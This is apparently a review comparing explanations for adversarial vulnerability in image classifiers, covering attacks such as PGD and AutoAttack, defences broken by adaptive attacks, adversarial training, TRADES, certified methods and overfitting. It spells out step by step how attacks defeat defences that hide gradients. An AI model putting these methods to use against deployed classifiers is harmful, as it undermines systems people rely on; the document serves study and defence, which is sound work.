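# Causes and remedies of adversarial vulnerability: robust training, better data, less overfitting and better features compared

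## Adversarial examples, how defences are tested, and what it means to treat a cause

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, without changing the correct answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and return a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would make it give a label they had chosen. The altered photographs printed in the paper look the same as the originals, but AlexNet labels them all as ostriches.

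Random noise harms a classifier much less than deliberate changes do. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise to pictures of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to 0%. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified some of the altered digits, an effect researchers call transfer.

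### Threat models and the two accuracies

A claim that a model is robust is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) also includes the attacker's goal. Most image studies assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's design and all its weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

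The attacker may usually change every pixel value at once, but each by at most ε, the perturbation budget, so the permitted changes form a box around the original image. Images typically store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift each value by up to eight steps in either direction. In notation, the limit is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the change and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. The usual budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. Researchers chose these budgets so that no change inside the box should alter the true label. Another common threat model, ℓ2, limits the overall (Euclidean) size of the change instead.

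Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is harder to pin down. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define it as the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which in practice puts it out of reach for networks of useful size. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that survive it. An image may survive because no adversarial example exists in its box, or because the attack missed one. A measured robust accuracy is thus an upper bound on the true one, and a weak attack yields a flattering number. (Methods that prove a lower bound also exist, but the bound is often far too low.)

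### Why many small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a change too small to see can matter. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and decides based on whether the total is above or below a threshold. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and the attacker may change each input by up to 8/255, or about 0.0314.

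To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.0314 × 0.01 = 0.000314 to the score, but all 3,072 contributions have the same sign, so together they add about 0.96. In general, the total is ε‖w‖₁, where ε is the budget and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 30.72. If the direction of each change is random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by ε‖w‖₂, about 0.017, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The deliberate change moves the score 55 times as far as the random one, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it grows with the size of the picture and reaches 388 at 224×224 pixels.

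This linear explanation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the arithmetic above should carry over to deep networks, because engineers build them out of nearly linear parts to make them easier to train. Others had suspected that the networks' extreme nonlinearity was the cause. From the linear assumption they derived a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which works out for each pixel whether raising or lowering it increases the model's error, then moves it by ε in that direction. With ε set to a quarter of the brightness range, the attack raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large change, but people still read the digits easily because they are almost pure black and white. In the full ten-digit task, a nonlinear network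 misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Training such a network on randomly perturbed digits hardly helped, as it still got 86.2% wrong.

The attack predicted by the linear view works on real networks, which is decent evidence for that view. But a shift of 0.96 changes the answer only if the score was already within 0.96 of the threshold, and the arithmetic does not explain why training produces weights and margins that leave so many images that close.

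### PGD, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

In a real network the best direction changes as the image changes, so a single step is rarely the best an attacker can do. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, takes many small steps instead. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write out the procedure. The attacker starts from a random point inside the box and computes the gradient of the loss, the number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each pixel value, the sign of the gradient shows which direction makes the answer worse. Every value then moves by a small step α in its own direction. If a value has left the box, the attacker puts it back on the nearest edge; this is the projection. Then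 the cycle repeats, perhaps a thousand times. In symbols:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here y is the correct label, L the loss and ∇L its gradient with respect to the pixels. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 2/255, a pixel that starts from its original value reaches the edge of the allowed range in four steps if the sign of its gradient stays the same. It then stays there unless the sign flips, which makes it move back. Attackers usually repeat the whole run from several random starts and keep any successful result. The same procedure can generate training examples, which is the basis of adversarial training.

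PGD was still the standard benchmark attack according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), but it can fail without any outward sign. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD without a gradient to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand produces this effect without changing any of its decisions. One CIFAR-10 model in their study had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under an improved PGD that used cross-entropy, and 40.22% under stronger attacks.

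Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein retested 49 models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in every case but one, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop was more than ten points for 13 models, and more than thirty for eight of those. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

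RobustBench is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Its organisers exclude three kinds of model that make standard attacks unreliable: those with zero gradients, those that use randomness when they classify, and those that run an optimisation loop on each input. They also flag an entry when Square Attack lowers its accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient-based attacks reached, because an attack that uses less information should not do better. They introduced this rule because of a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack lowered that to 18.5%, and Croce and colleagues lowered it to 7.4% by restarting Square Attack thirty times.

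In 2020, AutoAttack measured a robust accuracy of 44.04% for the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 98 models from RobustBench for the same budget, and the most robust of them reaches 75.28%, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%. That model still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, and its clean accuracy is 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

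An adaptive attack tests a defence more thoroughly than any fixed set of attacks. Its designer studies the finished defence, works out what it depends on, and builds an attack specifically for it, within the agreed threat model. This work is slow and requires specialists. Tramèr and colleagues argue that it cannot be automated, because no single strategy they used would have beaten every defence they examined. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since turned this question into a benchmark, which measures how well language models can break published image defences unaided.

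### The record of broken defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that were claimed, without formal proof, to withstand a white-box attacker. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, and they broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training, held up. One kept 47% accuracy under attack, and the other kept 15% under a smaller perturbation budget.

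Thermometer encoding is a defence that hides the gradient. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that at ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break up the linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial vulnerability. Because the encoding changes in jumps, it has no usable gradient. The inventors built a special attack to get round this, and under it they measured 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's answer, but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combined defence, which is worse than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

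There had been a clue in the original figures. Adversarial examples borrowed from another model brought the combined defence down to 67%, while the inventors' own attack, with full knowledge of the network, had stopped at 80%. Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- random guessing inside the box finds errors that a gradient-based attack misses;
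- a bigger budget brings no more successes;
- an attack with no limit on the change at all falls short of 100%.

Other defences in the group used randomness to hide the gradient. One randomly resized and padded each image before classification, and its developers considered an attack across many random choices computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues attacked it by averaging the gradient over random draws, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

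Defences continued to fail after testing habits improved. By 2020 the developers of nearly every new defence had tested it with an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented them all, using only known tools. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues say that nobody had yet shown the underlying ideas to work, but they do not call the ideas worthless. Carlini and Wagner had already evaded ten detection methods in 2017, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Including those ten, three papers account for thirty defences broken wholly or in part.

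Gradients can also vanish by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in networks that read marks on ballots, caused by rounding error in very confident models. Some defences that alter their input do work. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. One of them hid gradients in the usual way and failed against adaptive attacks, while those that rebuilt the most realistic images lost only a little accuracy.

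*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) estimates that the literature contains about 9,000 papers and finds no satisfactory long-term defence in it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* agrees that there is no satisfactory defence today. It reports that adversarial training holds up when tested but scales poorly with model size, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and reduces accuracy on clean inputs.

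### Three tests for a remedy

In most of these failures, the defence removed the gradient that attackers use to find adversarial examples but left the network's errors in place, so the adversarial examples still existed. This is why people look for the cause of the vulnerability and for remedies that act on it. Many remedies, including thermometer encoding, have been presented as doing so. This report checks those claims against three working criteria, which were chosen for this comparison and not taken from a published standard.

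If a proposed cause is real, changing it and nothing else should change robustness. For example, if scarce data is the cause, more data should raise robust accuracy with the same network and training method. Leaderboard rankings cannot show which change improved robustness, because the best entries change several things at once. Croce and colleagues found that the top models combined adversarial training with extra data, early stopping and averaged weights.

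*The gain survives adaptive attacks.* Thermometer encoding failed this test. The failure shows that the remedy doesn't work, but it doesn't settle whether the theory behind it is right, because either linearity was not the cause of the vulnerability or the encoding never really removed it.

*The gain extends to unseen attacks*, meaning kinds of change that the defence was neither trained nor tuned against. This is the most demanding of the three. A remedy that passes has probably changed more than the model's response to the kinds of change used in training and tuning. It may still have removed one of several real causes if it fails.

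There are four competing explanations for adversarial vulnerability. The first is that the training objective rewards low average error on ordinary inputs and ignores the worst input nearby. The second is that the model overfits, following its training examples so closely that what it learns does not hold for new ones. The third is that the data may be too scarce or too poor for any training method to produce a robust classifier. The fourth is that the model relies on the wrong features, patterns that predict the label well on ordinary images but that a small change can reverse or that were never part of what the label means.

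## The view that the training objective is at fault: robust optimisation

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to minimise its average loss on the training examples. This average is written E[L(θ, x, y)], where L is the loss, θ the weights, x an image, y its correct label and E the average over the data. It includes only the original images, so it does not depend on the network's answers when an image's pixels change by a few brightness steps. Two networks with the same average loss therefore count as equally good, even if one is right throughout the box around every image and the other is wrong somewhere in every box.

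People who blame the objective find adversarial examples unsurprising, because many settings of the weights give a low average loss and nothing steers training towards a robust one. The ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.0% under AutoAttack. The direct remedy is to include the worst case in the objective.

### The min-max objective and one step of training

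*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* gives the standard formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, for instance every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and in the outer minimum, the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Statisticians have studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no change in S can fool the network on that image, however the attacker searches for one.

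Adversarial training solves the two problems in alternation. One step goes like this:

1. The program draws a batch of training images with their labels.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs PGD on each image for, say, ten steps.
3. It feeds the altered images to the network with their original labels and computes the average loss.
4. It works out how that loss depends on each weight and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it.
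5. It discards the altered images, because they were made for weights that no longer exist, and attacks the next batch afresh.

In step 4 the program treats the altered images as fixed, although different weights would have led PGD to different images. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. It therefore matters whether PGD gets near the maximum, which nobody can check directly in a deep network.

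Madry and colleagues tested indirectly whether PGD finds close to the highest loss. They took individual test images and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points in the box of allowed perturbations. The runs ended at points far apart, but the loss at those points was nearly the same, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, so a network trained against PGD would resist the others too. The conjecture is unproven, and a rare point with much higher loss could still exist. Later testing has supported it, though. Their CIFAR-10 network had 46% robust accuracy in their own tests, and AutoAttack later lowered that only to 44.04%, at a time when many other published figures were falling sharply.

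The training objective matters a great deal. The ordinary network on RobustBench and the one from Madry and colleagues are both WideResNets, a common type of image classifier. They differ somewhat in depth but mainly in training objective, and robust accuracy is 0.0% for the first and 44.04% for the second. But the second network still fails on more than half of the test images under attack, and the result doesn't explain why ordinary training didn't produce a robust network, although it could have. Madry and colleagues also point to size, saying that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, because the boundary between classes has to bend around whole boxes instead of single points.

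### The linear case, worked out exactly

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum can be found without a search. Let the two labels be y = +1 and y = −1, and let the score be w·x + b. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, so the attacker wants the margin as low as possible.

Adding δ to the input changes the margin by y(w·δ), which is the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ over all inputs i. Since no δᵢ may exceed ε in size, no term can be lower than −ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches exactly that value by choosing δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), and can do so for every input at once because the box limits each input separately. Adding up the terms gives

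min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y(w·(x + δ) + b) = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

Robust training of a linear classifier is thus ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from every margin. In the earlier example with 3,072 inputs, the amount subtracted is 0.96, so an image with a margin of 0.5 drops to −0.46 and is misclassified. Its logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises from 0.47 to 0.95, and robust training tries to reduce the higher figure.

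The classifier can reduce the penalty relative to the margin by shifting weight from some inputs to others, but not by making all the weights larger, since both then grow in proportion. Suppose that the two classes are equally common and that input i is brighter in one class than in the other by 2μᵢ on average. A weight wᵢ of the right sign then adds |wᵢ|μᵢ to the average margin, and the worst-case perturbation subtracts ε|wᵢ|, so the weight raises the average worst-case margin only if μᵢ is greater than ε. A pixel that differs by six brightness steps between the classes has μᵢ = 3/255. Ordinary training can benefit from thousands of such pixels together, but when ε is 8/255 each of them lowers the average worst-case margin. This is a rule of thumb, because training minimises the average loss and not the average margin. In the linear case, then, the new objective changes which inputs the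 classifier relies on.

### TRADES and its weight β

The min-max objective has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one by splitting the error in two:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered images that the network misclassifies. Boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but would misclassify after some allowed change. The network from Madry and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 87.14%, so its natural error is 12.86%. It classifies a further 43.10% of the images correctly until AutoAttack alters them. Most of its failures under attack are therefore on images that it classifies correctly when they are unaltered.

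Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, that treats the two kinds of error separately. In the notation of *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), its loss for a labelled image is, in essence,

L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ ∈ S of KL( p(x + δ) ‖ p(x) )

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the labels, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss, and it is the only term that uses the correct label y. The right-hand term penalises any change in the network's answer inside the box, whether or not the answer was right, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The program finds the worst δ with a few steps of PGD, as before, but now uses them to maximise the divergence.

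The weight β sets how heavily training penalises instability relative to ordinary mistakes. At β = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training. If β is very large, training favours a network that gives the same answer to every image, which is stable but useless. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both extremes with points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. The example is limited because crossing into another stripe also changes the true label, so the altered points are not adversarial examples in the usual sense.

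TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was around 57%, which AutoAttack later reduced to 53.08%. It has 2.2 points more natural error and 11.3 points less boundary error than the network from Madry and colleagues.

In practice, raising β doesn't always bring the gain in robustness that the theory predicts. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used TRADES to train vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy was 71.22% at β = 2, 71.31% at β = 3 and 70.69% at β = 6. These small differences in robust accuracy may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the loss of clean accuracy brought any gain in robustness.

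### The record on CIFAR-10, and the case of MeanSparse

RobustBench shows the progress of this work at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each robust accuracy below is the lowest measured under any listed attack.

| Network | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
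| Additional unlabelled images | 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Additional data, larger network | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 50 million generated images, modified architecture | 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 300 million generated images, larger network | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Since TRADES, robust accuracy has risen by another twenty points and clean accuracy has recovered most of what it lost. The leading networks still use adversarial training, but their advantage over TRADES does not come mainly from a better objective. According to Wu and colleagues, robust accuracy stagnated while researchers refined loss functions and architectures, until images from generative models became available as training data. The gains in the first rows of the table can be attributed to the objective with some confidence, but it explains only part of the gains in the later rows. In scaling laws fitted to networks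 of this kind, robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

The table omits the best entry in VanillaBench, which Bunzel compiled in July 2026. This entry adds an operation called MeanSparse to the 73.71% network and reaches 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. MeanSparse keeps the trained weights unchanged but adds a step after the network's activation functions that replaces feature values close to their average with that average. The idea is that small departures from the average contain little information about the picture but much of the attacker's change.

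A step that flattens small variations also flattens the gradient, which is why the inventors of thermometer encoding overestimated its robustness. RobustBench therefore lists a second result for MeanSparse, from an attack based on the method Athalye and colleagues used to break that encoding. Under this attack, robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On another CIFAR-10 network it falls from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for the network alone. On CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, it falls from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the network alone. The adapted attack thus eliminates the gain from MeanSparse on all three networks. Bunzel's ranking still includes the gain because it uses only the AutoAttack column.

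Another addition to an adversarially trained network, a defence based on differential equations, also lost its apparent benefit under a stronger attack. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% against adversarial examples made for the network it was built on, which scores 66.56% by itself. For plain adversarially trained networks, retests listed on RobustBench lowered AutoAttack's figures by at most 0.13 points. Those retests mostly used longer versions of standard attacks rather than attacks designed for the particular network, but adversarial training adds no hidden step for an attacker to work around.

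The best supported figure on the leaderboard is therefore 73.71%. In 2025, Wu and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy of 74.97% for their largest transformer, with 95.76% clean accuracy. They measured the robust accuracy themselves with AutoAttack, and the network is not on RobustBench's list.

### What robust training costs

Most of the extra computation goes into finding the inner maximum. An ordinary training step sends a batch through the network once forwards to get the loss and once backwards to get the gradient. Ten steps of PGD add ten more passes in each direction, so each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips, and still managed only 3.18 updates a second with their largest network. They trained it for 10,000 epochs on images 32 pixels wide. If an epoch is 50,000 images, the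 size of the CIFAR-10 training set, training took about 43 hours on the whole cluster.

The obvious way to reduce computation is to replace PGD with a one-step attack. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reviews many methods that do this and explains that they are prone to catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under the one-step attack stays high while accuracy under PGD drops sharply at some point in training. The network has learned to resist the changes that one step can find but is still vulnerable to others in the box. The paper keeps the one-step attack and adds a penalty to the clean loss for how far the attack moves the network's scores, with extra weight on movement in the harmful direction. This improved several existing one-step methods. When the search inside the min-max objective is too weak, a network can reach a low training loss with little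 robustness.

Robust training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel measured the drop for 186 robust models under four threat models, and its size depends heavily on the comparison. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

| Threat model | Robust models | Against the best ordinary model | Against the median ordinary model | Against the same or a related architecture | Against exactly the same architecture |
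|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary model shows how much clean accuracy a buyer gives up in total, but it exaggerates the effect of the training objective, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs and in some cases far more training data. Limiting the comparison to the best model of the same year changes almost nothing, since the best ordinary models for CIFAR appeared by 2020. The right-hand column comes closest to isolating the effect of the objective, but Bunzel could find an exact match for only 90 of the models. Even an exact match leaves some doubt, because the clean accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10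 with ordinary training is 96.0% in Bunzel's source and 94.78% on RobustBench.

The averages also include many old models. On CIFAR-10 the ten most robust networks are 5.85 points behind the best ordinary one, about half the average gap for that budget. On CIFAR-100 the ten most robust are still 21.21 points behind. Some of the narrowing on CIFAR-10 comes from extra data rather than better robust training, because many of the leading networks learned from millions of generated images that the ordinary networks of the same design did not have.

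Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and picked out the training images so close to the decision boundary that a change of just 0.8/255 could push them over it. When they reduced the changes to these images during training, robust accuracy stayed about the same, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. Reducing the changes to the other images badly damaged robustness. This suggests that standard adversarial training loses some clean accuracy by changing images from which the network learns no robustness. The experiment does not settle whether all of the loss is avoidable, and one theoretical model from the debate about features implies that it is not.

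### Certified defences

Certified methods replace the search for an attack with a proof that none exists. In randomised smoothing, which RobustBench credits to Cohen and colleagues (2019), the program adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change with an overall (ℓ2) size below σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 1.16. The guarantee is that the answer stays the same, whether or not it was correct, and it holds with a chosen high probability because the program estimates p from samples. It covers only changes within that radius. A corner of the 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image is 1.74 away, outside the radius, and a slight rotation can be much further.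 Other methods prove results for the box itself. RobustBench lists a five-layer network from 2020 with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%, while AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. The network's clean accuracy is 44.73%, which gives it the largest gap in Bunzel's CIFAR-10 comparison, 54.77 points.

### Is adversarial training a patch?

Critics object that adversarial training protects the network only against the range of perturbations used in training, so an attacker can still rotate the picture or paste something onto it. In their view, the network is as fragile as before, and training has only moved its weak points.

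Madry and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2017. They wrote that, unlike defences against specific known attacks, their objective covers every change in S, including changes that future attacks might find. Later evidence supports them fairly well, since AutoAttack, which did not exist when they trained their network, lowered its accuracy by only two points. S can be any set of changes. They used the box because others had studied it, never claimed it was the right set, and named broader notions of similarity between images as an important direction for future work. A defender can add that every claim of robustness needs a threat model, so having one is not a weakness specific to adversarial training.

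This answers the objection that adversarial training defends against only one attack, but the objection that it defends against only one threat model is harder to answer. Training against a set of changes requires a description of the set precise enough for a program to search, and nobody can yet describe all the changes that leave a picture's correct label intact. Zhang and colleagues mention rotations, translations and deformations as attacks of another kind and set them aside, though they expect their framework to extend to them. So even if the objective is the whole problem, nobody knows how to write down the objective that would fix it. The box is a substitute for it, and how well it works depends on whether robustness inside the box carries over to changes outside it.

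## The view that overfitting is at fault

Researchers make two claims about overfitting and robustness. One is that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they have fitted chance patterns in their training data. The other is that continuing adversarial training past a certain point lowers robust accuracy on new images, because the network overfits the altered images it trains on. Either claim could be true without the other, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

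The ordinary network on RobustBench classifies 94.78% of new images correctly, so by the usual measure it hardly overfits. The claim that overfitting makes ordinary networks vulnerable therefore needs an explanation of how fitting accidental patterns in the training data can do harm that appears only under attack. One proposal is that the decision boundary tilts, and another is that the network memorises wrong labels.

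### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) began by doubting the linear explanation. The attacker's effect on a linear classifier's score grows with the number of pixels, but so does the score itself. They enlarged pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. The change needed to fool the classifier was about equally visible at both sizes.

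Their alternative starts from the fact that real images fill only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. In a simplified picture, the images are points on a sheet of paper, with cats on the left half and dogs on the right, and the classifier's boundary is a second sheet that cuts the first along the middle line. If the two sheets meet at right angles, a cat image has to move across the paper to reach the boundary. If the second sheet is tilted until it lies almost flat against the paper, it still separates cats from dogs along the same line, but it now passes just above or below every image. A tiny step off the paper then changes the classifier's answer, and ordinary test images don't expose this weakness because they lie on the paper.

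Tanay and Griffin calculated how little tilting the boundary can affect accuracy. Suppose the data have variance 1 along the sheet of paper and 0.000001 perpendicular to it, and the boundary's tilt from upright increases from 9° to 81°. If the data follow a normal distribution, only 0.2% of the points change sides. The distance from a point on the paper to the boundary is the distance along the paper times the cosine of the tilt. The cosine falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so the boundary becomes about six times closer. At 89° it is 57 times closer than at 9°, and 1.8% of the points have changed sides.

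A toy problem shows that overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, learned to use only the right half. Fooling it required turning that half grey, which a person would also find ambiguous, so there were no adversarial examples. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With a penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation, the classifier still made most of the unavoidable errors and tilted by only 3°. Without the penalty, it fitted every training image and tilted by 87°, and a barely visible, noise-like change could fool it.

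Handwritten 3s and 7s gave a similar result. As regularisation weakened over seven levels, the tilt rose from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest in the middle of the range. At the three weakest levels, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits hardly vary. Only the regularisation changed between runs, so for linear classifiers this is good evidence that overfitting causes vulnerability.

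For deep networks, Tanay and Griffin offer only a hypothesis, based on how similar the perturbations look, and one of their own experiments complicates it. They rescaled the digit images so that every direction had the same variance, then chose the regularisation that gave the best test performance. Test error was 1.5%, slightly better than without the rescaling, yet a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to switch the classifier's answer. The classifier was therefore extremely vulnerable even though the test set showed no overfitting. Tilting may still matter in deep networks even if overfitting doesn't cause it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions.

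### Memorised labels

Deep networks can fit every image in their training set, including the wrongly labelled ones, and still do well on new images. Theorists call this benign overfitting. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) argue in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it often harms robustness. If a network has memorised a training photograph of a cat mislabelled "dog", it will classify that photograph as a dog, and an attacker can make small changes to very similar cat photographs so that the network misclassifies them too.

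Their theorem gives conditions under which this makes a whole dataset vulnerable. In a simplified form, suppose the data fall into k equally common clusters of radius ρ, each containing a single class, and each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

m ≥ (k/η) · ln(k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every cluster contains a mislabelled training example. Two points in the same cluster are never more than 2ρ apart. An attacker with that budget can therefore fool any classifier that fits the training data perfectly, on every image. With 100 clusters, 1% wrong labels and δ = 0.05, the required number is 10,000 × ln(2,000), or about 76,000 examples. Clean accuracy need not suffer at all, because the classifier may be wrong only at the mislabelled points themselves.

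Sanyal and colleagues found that adding label noise made networks more vulnerable when the networks were trained to zero error on the training data. They also found wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. Adversarially trained networks had failed to fit some of these mislabelled images, as the theory would suggest. They had also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled images, which may explain part of their lower clean accuracy. But removing the wrong labels was not enough to make a network robust, and the researchers say that real classifiers are much more vulnerable than memorised noise can explain.

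Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, dropped the assumption of tidy clusters and proved a version for any data distribution. This version needs so much more data that, by their rough estimate, it would apply to MNIST at a budget of 0.2 only with about 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, although experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also showed that no better theorem of this general kind is possible, by constructing a distribution on which some classifier is robust almost everywhere despite fitting a number of noisy labels that grows exponentially with the dimension.

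The strong effect in experiments must therefore depend on the particular data or on how networks fit a wrong label. Perhaps they change their answer over a wide region when they only need to change it at one point. Paleka and Sanyal also found that mistakes by human labellers did less harm than random errors at the same rate, so experiments with random errors probably overstate the effect of ordinary labelling mistakes. Memorised labels do cause vulnerability, but probably only to a limited extent.

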